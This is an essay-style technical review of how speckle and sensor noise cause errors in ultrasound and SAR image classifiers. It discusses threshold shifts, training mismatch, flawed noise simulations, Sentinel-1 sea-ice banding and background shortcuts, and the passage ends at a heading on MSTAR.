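Speckle and sensor noise limit the information in an ultrasound image, but classifiers also fail on noisy images that still contain enough information to be classified correctly. Retraining the classifier may fix these errors, and sometimes changing its decision threshold is enough. Only a better scan will help when noise has removed the necessary information.

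### What counts as a noise-induced error

A noise-induced error is a wrong output caused by a disturbance that nobody chose with regard to the classifier. Let $f$ be the classifier, $s$ the patient together with the scanner's position and settings, $y$ the correct label and $n$ the disturbance. The error is noise-induced if

$$f(s, n) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad f(s, n_0) = y,$$

where $n_0$ is a reference condition and the distribution of $n$ does not depend on $f$. For sensor noise, the reference is the same echo without the noise. Speckle has no such zero point, because a coherent image of tissue always contains it. The natural comparison is with other random arrangements of the same scatterers. If the classifier gets most of those right and this one wrong, the speckle caused the error.

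Experiments usually report the loss of accuracy, which can understate the share of images misclassified because of noise. Suppose that noise turns $a$ right answers into wrong ones and $b$ wrong answers into right ones, out of $N$ images. Accuracy then falls by $(a - b)/N$, while the share of noise-induced errors is $a/N$. A network that loses 32 percentage points has therefore made at least 32 noise-induced errors per 100 images.

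### Three routes to a wrong answer

The earlier example of two equally common patches of tissue, with mean intensities of 1 and 2, can show two of the routes. With 16 independent pixels, the best rule is to answer "bright" when their average exceeds 1.39. Now let the receiver add noise with a mean intensity of 1 to both patches, while the program keeps its old threshold:

| Receiver noise | Threshold | Dark patch called bright | Bright patch called dark | Average error |
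|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| Mean intensity 1 | 1.39 (old) | 90.2% | 0.4% | 45.3% |
| Mean intensity 1 | 2.43 (best) | 19% | 23% | 21% |

The increase in error from 8.5% to 21% comes from information that the noise destroyed, which no program or person could recover from these pixels. The other 24 points come from a threshold that no longer fits the scores. Noise has raised every score, so the threshold that used to balance misses and false alarms now produces almost entirely false alarms when it errs. The program still finds nearly every bright patch, so its recall alone would look excellent.

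A neural network can also fail through mismatch, when noise makes an image unlike the training data without destroying the evidence in it. Suppose a network has learned that malignant tumours tend to have irregular edges. Noise drawn separately for each pixel roughens every edge, but more in some images than in others. Benign tumours may then score higher than malignant ones, and changing the decision threshold cannot correct that ranking. Training on similarly noisy images might correct it, because the network could learn to measure the edge over a longer stretch.

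The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a common measure, helps distinguish these causes of error. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Raising all the scores equally doesn't change the AUC, so if accuracy falls and the AUC does not, the error comes from the threshold. If the AUC falls but recovers after training on noisy images, the problem was a mismatch between the training and test images. If it doesn't recover, the noise has probably destroyed the evidence, although the retraining may have been poor. Proving that the evidence survives is easier, because it takes only one other classifier that classifies the same noisy images correctly.

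### Two networks that failed in opposite directions

*Image Noise Reveals Weaknesses in Breast Ultrasound AI* summarises an experiment by Arriz-Jorquiera and colleagues that compared a small custom network with Inception V3, a larger network pretrained on other images. Both classified BUSI images as normal, benign or malignant. The researchers trained them on clean images, then tested them with three kinds of added noise, each at low, moderate and high levels. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel, Poisson noise fluctuates more where the image is brighter, and the speckle noise was meant to imitate the grain of a real scan.

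On clean images, the small network had an accuracy of 72% and a malignant recall of only 49%, compared with 91% and 83% for Inception V3. At the highest noise level, the small network's accuracy fell by about 26 points to roughly 46% under Gaussian noise, its worst case, while Inception V3's fell by about 32 points to roughly 59% under Poisson noise, its own worst case. A program that labelled every BUSI scan benign would be right 56% of the time, so Inception V3 under Poisson noise was hardly more accurate than that.

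Speckle changed accuracy less, though severe speckle still reduced the share of cancers that the networks found. Researchers had run similar tests on breast ultrasound for several years, and their results also depended heavily on the network and the type of noise.

The most important difference between the two networks is the type of error they made, which accuracy does not measure. As the noise increased, Inception V3 labelled more malignant images benign. Under severe Gaussian or Poisson noise, the small network sometimes labelled more images malignant, including benign ones, so its higher malignant recall was not an improvement.

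A threshold shift would produce opposite movements like these. A three-class network has no explicit threshold, but noise can still change its answer by raising one class's score relative to the others. Lost evidence cannot explain most of the fall in the small network's accuracy, which recovered to 72% after training on equally noisy images. Accuracy and recall alone can't separate mismatch from a threshold shift, and the two probably occurred together.

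The design has flaws that make the exact numbers unreliable. BUSI supplies a mask for each scan, a black-and-white picture of the lesion's outline, and the researchers included these masks among the images the networks had to classify. Masks are far easier to classify than scans because they show the lesion's shape without speckle, and an empty mask means a normal breast. The researchers also split the data without keeping each scan and its mask together, so a network could train on the outline of a tumour and then be tested on the scan of the same tumour. The duplicate images in BUSI add to the problem.

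All this probably inflated the scores on clean images, and it may also have inflated the drops caused by noise. If a network recognises an image because it has seen a nearly identical one before, its score can fall further when noise disguises the image. Poisson noise is also an odd choice for ultrasound, because it describes the counting of separate particles, such as photons in an X-ray detector, and an ultrasound probe does not count particles. The largest drop in the experiment therefore came from a kind of noise that ultrasound scanners do not produce.

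Added noise has had little effect on some other networks. *A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features* describes a program that draws boxes around breast lesions. After training on clean images, it was tested with Gaussian noise, speckle and blur, and its mean average precision, the usual measure for such boxes, never fell by more than 1.47%. *An Efficient Cross-Modal Interaction and Dynamic Fusion Network* presents a classifier that combines the ordinary B-mode image with images of blood flow and tissue stiffness. Adding 10% Gaussian noise to the B-mode image alone left its accuracy about the same, at 75.5%, perhaps partly because the other two images were intact.

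### The same speckle, with losses from 0.6% to 44.1%

Radhachandran, Ivezić and colleagues (2026), in *US-JEPA*, ran a broader test. US-JEPA is a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from unlabelled images so that others can adapt it to many tasks. It learned from about 5.1 million ultrasound frames by using the visible parts of each picture to predict features of the hidden parts, rather than their pixels. An older ultrasound network, URFM, produced the target features. A variant, USrc-JEPA, ignored the black borders and text around the picture.

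For each of eight diagnostic and recognition tasks, the researchers froze the networks and trained a single linear layer on clean images to turn the features into a class. They then degraded the test images in three ways, each with three levels of severity $\epsilon = 1, 2, 3$. Blur spread each pixel with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\epsilon$ pixels. Loss of contrast pulled every grey level towards the median, leaving 70%, 50% or 30% of its original distance. For speckle, they replaced the image $I$ with

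$$I\,(1 + \eta),$$

where $\eta$ starts as Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.35\epsilon$. They smoothed $\eta$ to give it a grain, using a wider filter at higher severity. If this filter takes a plain average, widening it also weakens the noise, so the three levels may differ less in strength than the formula suggests.

The widest spread of results came from a set called BUTTERFLY, where the task is to tell which organ or view a hand-held scanner is showing. The scores here are macro F1 out of 100:

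| Network | Clean score | Loss under severe speckle | Score under severe blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-JEPA | 90.8 | 0.6% | 80.8 |
| USrc-JEPA | 91.5 | 9.8% | 70.9 |
| USFM (another ultrasound network) | 92.4 | 25% | 59.8 |
| URFM | 92.7 | 44.1% | 17.8 |

The four classifiers' scores on clean images differ by less than two points, and their ranking there is exactly the reverse of their ranking under speckle and blur. Choosing the one with the highest clean score would therefore have meant choosing the most fragile.

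All four networks received the same degraded images, and US-JEPA still classified them almost as well as before. The images therefore still contained the information needed for the task, so lost evidence cannot explain URFM's loss of 44.1%. This conclusion applies only to this task. One can recognise a bladder or a four-chamber view of the heart from coarse shapes, and the clean scores suggest that BUTTERFLY is easy. The same speckle might destroy the evidence for a diagnosis that depends on fine texture.

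Radhachandran and colleagues attribute the stability to the training method, which is supposed to favour overall structure over individual pixels. According to their list of training settings, however, US-JEPA and its variant were trained on images with blur, artificial speckle and altered contrast, the same three kinds of disturbance as in the test. That exposure is a simpler explanation, though theirs may be right. They also retrained URFM and other methods on their own data, but reported the stress test only for the original URFM and USFM. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of training on disturbed images.

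Training did not protect the networks in every case. On a gallbladder-cancer task, severe loss of contrast reduced the performance of the two new networks by 47% and that of URFM by only 6.2%. A classifier's resistance to speckle is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to loss of contrast, and the ranking of two networks can change with both the disturbance and the organ.

### Changing only the compression setting

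A scanner setting can make a classifier fail by changing how visible the existing noise is, even if the noise does not increase. *Impact of ultrasound image reconstruction method on breast lesion classification* (Byra, Sznajder and colleagues, 2018) used the raw echoes from 251 breast tumours, 94 of them malignant, to produce several B-mode images from the same scan, with identical speckle and sensor noise.

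They varied only the range of the logarithmic compression. If the range is $D$ decibels, an echo that is $x$ decibels weaker than the strongest one gets the grey level

$$255\left(1 - \frac{x}{D}\right),$$

and anything weaker than $D$ turns black. An echo 30 decibels below the maximum appears at level 64 with a range of 40 decibels and at level 128 with a range of 60. The contrast of the grain changes too: the standard deviation of fully developed speckle is about 36 grey levels at the narrower setting and 24 at the wider one. Doctors choose among such settings according to whether they want to see the speckle pattern or the edges more clearly.

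The researchers used Inception V3 to extract features and trained a simple classifier on them, keeping each patient's images on one side of the split. These are the AUCs:

| Trained on | Tested at 40 dB | Tested at 50 dB | Tested at 60 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.843 | 0.772 | 0.729 |
| 50 dB | 0.731 | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| 60 dB | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.801 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.826 | 0.828 |

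A classifier trained at 40 decibels had an AUC of 0.843 on test images at the same setting and 0.729 on test images at 60 decibels. Comparing classifiers on the same test images is more informative, because each has the same evidence available. On test images at 40 decibels, the classifier trained at that setting reached 0.843 and the one trained at 60 reached 0.711. The gap of 0.13 is therefore due to the mismatch between training and test settings. A threshold shift can't explain it, since the AUC does not depend on a threshold. The gap was larger for a second network, VGG19, which reached 0.844 after training at 40 decibels and 0.636 after training at 50.

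Widening the range from 50 to 60 decibels barely reduced the Inception V3 classifier's performance, while narrowing it from 50 to 40 reduced performance by 0.08. A narrower range turns more of the weak echoes into flat black areas, so the classifier may have lost texture it relied on. This explanation is consistent with Byra and colleagues' observation that the 40-decibel setting removes speckle from weak echoes. They add that depth has a similar effect within a single image, because a deeper echo is weaker and falls on a different part of the compression curve.

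A follow-up, *Impact of Ultrasound Image Reconstruction Method on Breast Lesion Classification* (Byra, Sznajder and colleagues, 2019), reports much larger effects, but they are best and worst cases. The researchers trained classifiers at 50 decibels and tested them at settings between 45 and 55. For each test image, they used the known diagnosis to pick the setting that gave the worst result, which lowered VGG19's AUC from 0.858 to 0.592, close to chance. Picking the best setting for each image instead raised the AUC to 0.970.

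Under the definition above, these errors are not noise-induced, because someone chose the disturbance with the classifier in mind. The two figures are the limits of what small changes to this setting can do. An operator adjusting the image for visibility would get a result between them, most likely much closer to 0.858 than to either limit. The experiment does show that, for some patients, a small change can make a correct classification wrong. The predicted probability of malignancy for one benign mass rose from 31% to 62%, though the two images look very similar.

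### Noise added to a finished image

Except for the work on compression, all the experiments so far add noise to a finished B-mode image, and this practice remains common. *Wavelet-Enhanced CNN for Breast Ultrasound Classification Under Speckle Noise* (Onjun, Sritarapipat and Kaennakham, 2026) ran 108 experiments with three levels of simulated speckle. *FSS-Net* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which outlined carotid arteries, reported that the Dice score fell by only 0.2% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.28 decibels. On the usual definition, noise at that ratio has about a ninth of the signal's amplitude, whereas fully developed speckle, before compression, has a spread of about half its mean. The test therefore added mild noise to images that speckle had already affected far more strongly.

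The basic weakness of testing classifiers by adding synthetic speckle is that the original image already has speckle. The test image therefore has two speckle patterns, one from the patient's tissue and one from a random-number generator, a combination no scanner produces. Varying the speckle from low to high is also unrealistic, because the physics fixes the relative spread in raw data. Real scans differ in the size of the speckle grain relative to the lesion and in their later processing.

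Compression also makes the multiplicative formula wrong. After compression, the grain should be about equally strong in bright and dark areas, but multiplying the grey levels by $1 + \eta$ makes it stronger in bright areas. If $\eta$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, the added grain has a standard deviation of 40 grey levels where the image is at level 200, and 4 where it is at level 20. Real speckle has a standard deviation of about 24 in both places at a range of 60 decibels. Gaussian noise also lacks real speckle's long tail towards black.

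Many tests also draw the noise separately for each pixel, and most networks shrink the image before classifying it. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise but barely changes a speckle grain several pixels wide. The result of a test may therefore depend on whether the researchers added noise before or after resizing. Radhachandran and colleagues reduce this problem by smoothing their speckle.

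Sensor noise enters the signal that each transducer element records, before beamforming. *Investigating Pulse-Echo Sound Speed Estimation in Breast Ultrasound with Deep Learning* (2023) adds noise at this stage because simulated training data would otherwise lack the electronic noise of real equipment. If 64 elements contribute equally to a pixel, beamforming lowers the power of independent noise by a factor of 64 relative to the echo. Time gain compensation makes the remaining noise strongest at depth. Noise added evenly to a finished image is not reduced by beamforming and does not increase with depth.

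Scanner settings also change the noise. In *Assessing imaging performance of ultrasound systems using a random hypoechoic sphere phantom*, researchers scanned a test object filled with small dark spheres. Moving the scanner's two focal points from 1 and 2 centimetres to 3 and 4 centimetres moved the depth of the best signal-to-noise ratio from 1.1 to 3.8 centimetres. Narrowing the display range from 84 to 42 decibels seemed to improve the ratio, but probably only because it cut off some of the noise. In a clinic, the noise would also differ from patient to patient, since some lesions lie deeper or behind tissue that absorbs more sound. Adding the same amount of noise to every image removes that link between the noise and the case.

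Noise tests can omit some of the most troublesome disturbances. Radhachandran and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not capture shadows or movement. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes artificial shadows and reverberation for ultrasound among its 40 disturbances for medical images. Of the 15 that reduced the performance of outlining programs the most, 9 were specific to one kind of imaging. This suggests that general-purpose noise tests miss important failures, but the outlining results are for skin, bowel, brain and eye images, so ultrasound may differ.

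Cui and colleagues tried to make the disturbances comparable by adjusting each one until the image had lost a set amount of structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images are. However, similarity is at best a moderate predictor of a classifier's behavior. *UltraPIPS* (2026) used a generative network to alter heart scans in realistic ways and compared several measures of the distance between the original and altered images. The best measure had an overall rank correlation of 0.50 with the confidence of a network that identifies the view.

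Artificial noise may make classifiers look either worse or better than they would in a clinic. Independent pixel noise is unlike anything in the training images and may cause failures that no patient's scan would. But a network that passes every such test can still mistake a shadow for a tumour. The experiments do show that networks with similar scores on clean images can react very differently to the same disturbance. The size of a drop in score, such as 26 or 32 points, applies only to the simulation that produced it.

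### What happens between real datasets

Real scans from other hospitals avoid the problem of simulation but differ in many other ways. In *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, Wang (2026) trained and tested classifiers on four public datasets (BUSI, BUS-BRA, BrEaST and BUS-UCLM) to separate benign from malignant lesions. Wang used a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides the image into small squares and learns how they relate. Each combination of datasets was run from five random starts.

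The mean AUC was 0.801 when training and test images came from the same collection and 0.719 when they came from different collections. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for benign and for malignant lesions, fell from 0.723 to 0.635 at a probability threshold fixed in advance at 0.5. Across collections, AUC ranged from 0.513, with training on BUS-UCLM and testing on BUSI, to 0.905, with training on BUS-BRA and testing on BUSI.

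If the scores for benign and malignant lesions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.801 allows a balanced accuracy of at most 0.725, almost exactly what Wang measured within collections. An AUC of 0.719 allows at most 0.659, but the measured value was 0.635. By this rough estimate, poorer ranking of the lesions caused about 6.5 of the 9 points lost, and a misplaced threshold caused the rest. Setting a new threshold at each hospital would therefore recover only about 2.5 points.

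Some of the gap may come from overlap between the training and test sets. Wang kept each patient's images together wherever the files identified the patient, but the BUSI files have 780 identifiers for 600 women, so the same woman, or a duplicate of the same picture, could still appear in both sets. That would raise the scores within a collection and make the fall between collections look larger than it is.

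Noise is only one possible cause of the errors. The collections also differ in scanners, settings, framing, patients and the way doctors marked the lesions, and Wang treats the shift as a mixture of all these. Much of the problem seems to come from outside the lesion. When Wang cropped each image to the lesion and a narrow margin, mean AUC across collections rose from 0.666 to 0.805 for the transformer and from 0.672 to 0.735 for the convolutional network. Cropping removes the surrounding tissue, the scanner's on-screen text and the framing, but leaves the speckle and sensor noise inside the lesion unchanged. It also shows the lesion at a larger scale, which may account for part of the gain, and it requires someone to find the lesion first.

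## Errors caused by noise in radar classifiers

An ultrasound image can be cropped so that the lesion fills most of it, but in most radar images the object of interest is tiny. *Pretraining Linear-Time Foundation Models on Information-Thin SAR Images* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.07 million SAR images from 29 public datasets with ordinary photographs. In the most uniform small blocks of the SAR images, the standard deviation was 32% of the mean, against 2.8% in the photographs. Raw single-look intensity would give 100%, so averaging or compression had probably smoothed many of these images. In four datasets for object detection, the labelled objects covered a median of 1.7% of the SAR image, against 38.6% of a photograph. A SAR classifier therefore has to rely on a few bright points among a great deal of speckle.

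### How noise reaches the decision

The bright points on a vehicle are mostly corners and flat plates that send much of the pulse straight back. Speckle from the ground hardly changes them, but two of these points can interfere with each other. For example, two equal reflectors on a tank might be half a metre apart, one above the other. If they are at the same distance from a 9.6-gigahertz radar, they share a resolution cell. Tilting the line of sight by 0.9 degrees then changes the difference between their round trips by half a wavelength, which is enough to turn a bright pixel dark.

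MSTAR's standard test already includes changes of this kind, because the radar pointed down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. Networks still score about 99%, so they evidently tolerate some flickering of the bright points, but larger differences in angle cause more errors.

Weak echoes are more vulnerable to receiver noise. The radar shadow behind a vehicle reveals its outline and contains almost nothing but receiver noise. If the ground's echo is ten times as strong as the noise, the ground looks 11 times as bright as the shadow. If the noise grows tenfold, the ratio falls to 2. The two patches in the earlier example had the same ratio, and the best possible rule was still wrong 8.5% of the time with 16 independent pixels.

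The noise level depends on how the radar is used. Doubling the distance to the ground raises the noise floor of a SAR image about eightfold if nothing else changes. A finer-resolution mode also raises it, because a cell half as long contains half as much ground and returns half the energy, while the noise in the cell stays the same. The viewing angle matters because smooth surfaces return less energy as the radar's line of sight gets closer to the horizontal.

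He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Research Progress of Deep Learning Technology for Imaging Parameter Sensitivity*, discuss imaging geometry, radar parameters and noise as three influences on SAR recognition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) makes a similar division, listing new sensors and imaging conditions under generalisation and speckle under robustness. However, noise level and geometry both change when a classifier is used on images from a new satellite, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show which change was responsible.

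### Training on clean images and testing on noisy ones

The most detailed accuracy figures by noise level come from MSTAR. In 2023, Zhai, Liao and colleagues trained ten networks on the images as supplied and tested them on images with added noise, averaging the results of ten runs. They had cropped every image from 128 by 128 pixels to 64 by 64 to remove background. To make the noise, they multiplied each pixel by

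$$\min(e^{Z}, a),$$

where $Z$ is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution and $a$ is a ceiling between 0.7 and 1. These are some of the accuracies at $a = 1$, which they treated as the mildest level:

| Network | No added noise | Noise with $a = 1$ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCA-SSL (their own) | 98.2% | 93.6% | 4.6 |
| ResNet18 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 21.5 |
| A-ConvNet | 95.2% | 63.6% | 31.6 |
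| EfficientNetV2 | 99.3% | 57.5% | 41.8 |
| Wavelet-SRNet | 97.5% | 50.3% | 47.2 |
| Kwak's network | 98.8% | 36.3% | 62.5 |

Accuracy on clean images is again a poor predictor of accuracy under noise. EfficientNetV2 scored highest on clean images but lost almost twice as many points as ResNet18 when noise was added. A network that Kwak and colleagues had designed to be insensitive to speckle lost the most.

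Dual consistency alignment self-supervised learning (DCA-SSL) first trains a network without labels. The network receives each image together with several noisy copies, and the training penalises it for giving the copies different features from the original. A second penalty makes it treat an image and its copies as one class, separate from all other images. The network then learns the vehicle types from images without added noise.

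Since DCA-SSL classified 93.6% of the noisy images correctly, the noise must have left most of the information needed for classification intact. The other networks' losses of 20 to 60 points are therefore largely due to a mismatch with their training data or to shifted scores. DCA-SSL had an advantage because the first stage of its training included the same type and range of noise, so the result does not show how well it would classify images with another type.

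Exposure to noise does not explain everything, however. Zhai and colleagues also mixed noise into the first stage of training for other self-supervised methods, and those still failed at the lower settings of $a$. One of them, BYOL, shows this clearly. The brightness and spread in this table follow from the noise formula:

| Ceiling $a$ | Average brightness left | Relative spread of the added noise | BYOL accuracy | DCA-SSL accuracy |
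|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 100% | 0% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 76% | 39% | 86.1% | 93.7% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 36% | 79.4% | 93.6% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 33% | 61.8% | 93.5% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 30% | 36.3% | 93.4% |

The comparison may not be quite fair, because Zhai and colleagues say they used only a tenth of the labelled images here, while DCA-SSL's scores match the ones it got with all of them. But even with a sixteenth of the labelled images, DCA-SSL scored 88.5% at $a = 0.7$.

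The noise itself is a more serious problem. Zhai and colleagues describe a lower $a$ as stronger speckle, but lowering $a$ darkens the image and slightly weakens its grain. Stronger speckle therefore cannot explain BYOL's fall from 86% to 36%. Darkening is the more likely cause, and rescaling every image to the same average brightness might prevent part of the loss. The noise also never brightens a pixel, whereas real single-look speckle puts 37% of the pixels in a uniform field above the true mean. The experiment is good evidence that these networks are fragile, but its noise levels do not correspond to any number of looks.

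Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Enhanced Noise Removal-based SAR Image Recognition using DnCNN and Wavelet Transform*, multiplied MSTAR images of eight targets by Gaussian noise with a mean of 1, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. On the usual definition of that ratio, the noise has a standard deviation of about 32% of the mean. The average recognition rate fell from 99.5% to about 94% for a convolutional network and from 91% to about 58% for a vision transformer.

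The difference between the two networks is probably real, although the convolutional network's macro F1 under noise (0.868) is surprisingly low given that it recognises 94% of each class on average. Choi and colleagues note that transformers depend on large datasets. They had only 5,173 training images, so their transformer may have learned less stable features than it would have from more data.

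Many other MSTAR tests add Gaussian noise instead of imitating speckle. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) notes that this is the typical way to simulate noise on the dataset.

### Ships, and results without a noise scale

Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *FSCE*, describe their classifier as noise-resilient but report its accuracy only on ordinary test images. During training, they added speckle from a gamma distribution with five looks, which has a relative spread of 45%. The classifier scored 99.59% on MSTAR but only 76.42% on OpenSARShip (ship images from Sentinel-1) and 89.32% on FUSARShip (ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3). A plain ResNet18 scored 72.17% and 83.01% on the two ship datasets.

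The method rests on a claim about how noise spreads through a network. Lin and colleagues argue that each layer can amplify a disturbance, so they filter the signal after the network's first block, using wavelets to separate fine detail from coarse structure. For a small disturbance $\eta$ and an activation function $\sigma$, the layer's output changes by about

$$\sigma'(W * F)\,\eta,$$

where $F$ is the input to the layer and $W$ its filters. Lin and colleagues call the slope $\sigma'$ a noise gain. In a ResNet this slope is either 0 or 1, so the activation can block noise or pass it on but cannot amplify it. Any amplification has to come from the filters.

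The main evidence for the method is that moving the wavelet step to the last block lowered accuracy on FUSARShip from 89.32% to 82.52%. On OpenSARShip, the same move lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, or two ships in a test set that the percentages imply had 424. The method also appears to have been tuned on the test images, because the ship data was divided only into training and test sets and the best "validation" scores in the tuning search are identical to the final results. The gains over ResNet18 may be real, but they don't show that the method resists noise, because it wasn't tested at several noise levels.

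One detection experiment applies speckle to scenes that contain more than vehicles. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes a network that combines each SAR image with an optical one and reduces the influence of whichever is less useful. On the M4-SAR dataset, this raised mean average precision from 74.8 to 80.6 with simulated speckle in the SAR image, and from 65.2 to 77.6 with clouds in the optical image.

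The original detector therefore did better when the SAR image was speckled than when the optical image was cloudy. The simulated clouds may have been more severe than the simulated speckle, or the detector may rely more on the optical image. The loss from speckle cannot be calculated without scores for undisturbed images.

A shared benchmark would make such results easier to compare. *REOBench* (2025) tests networks for Earth observation under disturbances such as haze, blur, missing data and Gaussian noise, but it uses optical images and has no speckle test. SAR seems to have no equivalent, so each research group chooses its own noise formula and defines "severe" noise in its own way.

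### False bands in sea-ice maps

The best-documented failure from real sensor noise involves the European Space Agency's (ESA) Sentinel-1 satellites. In their extra-wide mode, they image a strip about 400 kilometres across, which makes them useful for mapping Arctic sea ice. The radar steers its beam electronically to cover the strip in five parallel sub-swaths. It transmits horizontally polarised waves and records the horizontally polarised part of the echo as the HH channel and the vertically polarised part as the HV channel.

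HV echoes are much weaker than HH echoes, especially from open water and newly formed ice, so they often lie close to the noise floor. The noise floor also differs between sub-swaths, which can produce broad stripes with sharp edges in an HV image of uniform water. Each sub-swath also has a finer pattern called scalloping, because the steered beam records the middle of each burst of pulses more strongly than its ends.

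These stripes can cause a program to label water as ice. Suppose water returns 1 unit in HV, ice returns 3, and the program labels anything above 2.5 as ice. In a sub-swath with a noise level of 0.5, water measures 1.5 and the program labels it correctly. If the noise level in the next sub-swath is 2, water there measures 3, and the program labels it as ice across the full width of the sub-swath.

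ESA supplies noise vectors with each image, which give the expected noise power so that users can subtract it. Park, Korosov and Babiker (2017), in *Efficient thermal noise removal of Sentinel-1 image*, observed that many sea-ice applications neglected this noise. In the example, subtraction brings the water back to 1 in both sub-swaths but leaves the fluctuations, whose standard deviation over ten looks is

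$$\frac{\mu + \nu}{\sqrt{10}},$$

with $\mu$ for the echo and $\nu$ for the noise. This gives 0.47 in the first sub-swath and 0.95 in the second. The water now has the same brightness on both sides of the border but is twice as grainy on one side, and a network that recognises ice by its texture can still see a boundary.

In *Textural Noise Correction for Sentinel-1 TOPSAR Cross-Polarization Channel Images* (2019), Park, Won and colleagues concluded that subtraction alone cannot correct these distortions. *Denoising Sentinel-1 Extra-Wide Mode Cross-Polarization Images over Sea Ice* (2020) reported that the noise left after subtraction significantly affects ice detection.

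*Sea Ice Classification of SAR Imagery Based on Convolution Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks trained to separate ice from water in 31 scenes from north of Svalbard, after ESA's noise removal. The networks classified patches of usually 32 by 32 pixels, and the best reached a validation accuracy of 99.79%. On four new scenes from the same region, the remaining noise caused severe banding in the maps from a simple three-layer network. A deeper network, VGG-16, handled the noise much better when the researchers trained it from scratch with altered copies of the images, but some traces remained.

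The high validation score gave little indication that noise would produce false ice in the new maps. The researchers cut patches at intervals of 10 pixels, so neighbouring patches shared most of their content. If they assigned patches to the training and validation sets at random, near-copies would have appeared in both. They judged the new maps by eye, so they did not measure how much false ice the noise produced.

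Leaving out the noisy cross-polarised channel did not solve the problem, because the networks could not coherently separate ice from water with HH alone. *Partial Label Learning with Focal Loss for Sea Ice Classification* (2024) likewise describes the cross-polarised channel as crucial for detecting certain types of ice, even though noise limits its usefulness for machine learning.

### What better noise correction changed

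*AI4SeaIce* (Stokholm, Wulf and colleagues, 2022) compared two noise corrections on the same Greenland scenes. ESA's version 2.9 removes the scalloping well. The correction from Norway's Nansen Environmental and Remote Sensing Center also rescales the remaining fluctuations window by window to reduce the extra grain that subtraction leaves. The paper describes the uncorrected grain as resembling small ice floes, which makes it especially troublesome for mapping sea ice.

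In one study, researchers trained U-Nets, networks that label every pixel, on 306 scenes to estimate the percentage of ice. They tested them on 23 scenes that professional ice analysts considered difficult. They measured performance with $R^2$, which is 100% for perfect estimates and 0% for always predicting the average. The best network scored 86.34%, which was 8.44 points higher than a standard U-Net with ESA's noise correction.

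That gain comes from two changes. The best network used the Nansen correction and had eight levels instead of four, so it based each classification on an area about 245 kilometres wide instead of 15. Sub-swaths average 80 kilometres in width, so the larger network could compare several of them, while the smaller one often covered only one.

The two effects are easier to separate in one scene from Baffin Bay, where the standard network with ESA's correction had labelled part of a solid ice cover as open water. On this scene, a three-level network with the Nansen correction scored higher than any of the networks with three to six levels that used ESA's. Across the whole test, the Nansen correction helped small networks the most, which makes sense if the wider view of larger networks partly compensates for uneven noise. The larger networks, though, produced smoother maps and lost some detail.

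The scores are a little optimistic because Stokholm and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on the test scenes. The reference maps are also uncertain, since human analysts' estimates of ice concentration differ by 20 percentage points on average and sometimes by as much as 60.

*Enhancing sea ice segmentation in Sentinel-1 images with atrous convolutions* (2023) reports that the banding had little or no effect, even in networks that label every pixel of a full scene. The paper attributes this to the network receiving the viewing angle as an extra input and learning how noise and echo strength vary with it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the patch classifiers from Svalbard also received the angle and still produced bands. A network that processes whole scenes also uses information from a wider area, which probably matters more.

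A network that has learned the noise pattern also depends on that pattern staying the same. If ESA changes its processing, or someone applies the network to images from another satellite, the learned relationship between angle and noise may no longer hold. The network would then need retraining, even if the new images were less noisy.

### A stated noise floor

Sentinel-1 data comes with an estimate of the noise level. Users can compare each pixel with this estimate, exclude areas where the echo is too weak, or give the estimate to the network as another input. The Svalbard researchers proposed the last option as a next step.

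A B-mode ultrasound file, by contrast, usually does not state the grey level of pure receiver noise at a given depth. That level could be measured from a recording made with the transmitter switched off, but this requires access to the scanner and the settings from the original examination. Hospitals seldom keep such recordings with their images, so a network trained on old scans cannot receive the noise level as an input.

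Converting a calibrated SAR product into an ordinary image for machine learning removes this advantage. For example, a classifier that receives only the 8-bit grey levels of ATRNet-STAR cannot directly distinguish a dark surface from one whose signal is below the noise floor.

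## Classifiers that recognise the background instead of the object

The speckled ground around a vehicle can also raise a classifier's score. If every training image of one type of tank shows the same patch of grass, a network can learn to recognise the grass instead of the tank. This is called a background shortcut, which means that the classifier relies on surroundings or traces of the equipment that happen to go with a class in the training data.

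Noise unrelated to the label can cause errors only by obscuring the evidence for it. A background shortcut arises when the brightness or texture of the background grain differs between classes in the training images, and the network uses that difference to classify them correctly. Errors start when the background no longer matches the class, for example because a tank has moved to different ground, and they can occur in an image with very little noise. Averaging more looks would not prevent them, since it makes the texture of the ground easier to measure.

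An invented example shows why training favours reliance on the background. Two types of vehicle are equally common. The vehicle's own echoes indicate the right type in 80% of images, and the background independently does so in 90%. The two conflict in 26 of every 100 images, and the background is right in 18 of those. The most accurate rule for the training data is therefore to follow the background every time, which gives 90% accuracy and ignores the vehicle. In a new place where the background is unrelated to the type, the same rule is right half the time, while the vehicle's echoes alone would still give 80%. In real images, the strength of each cue varies, so a real network would use some of both.

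### Warnings about MSTAR since 2004

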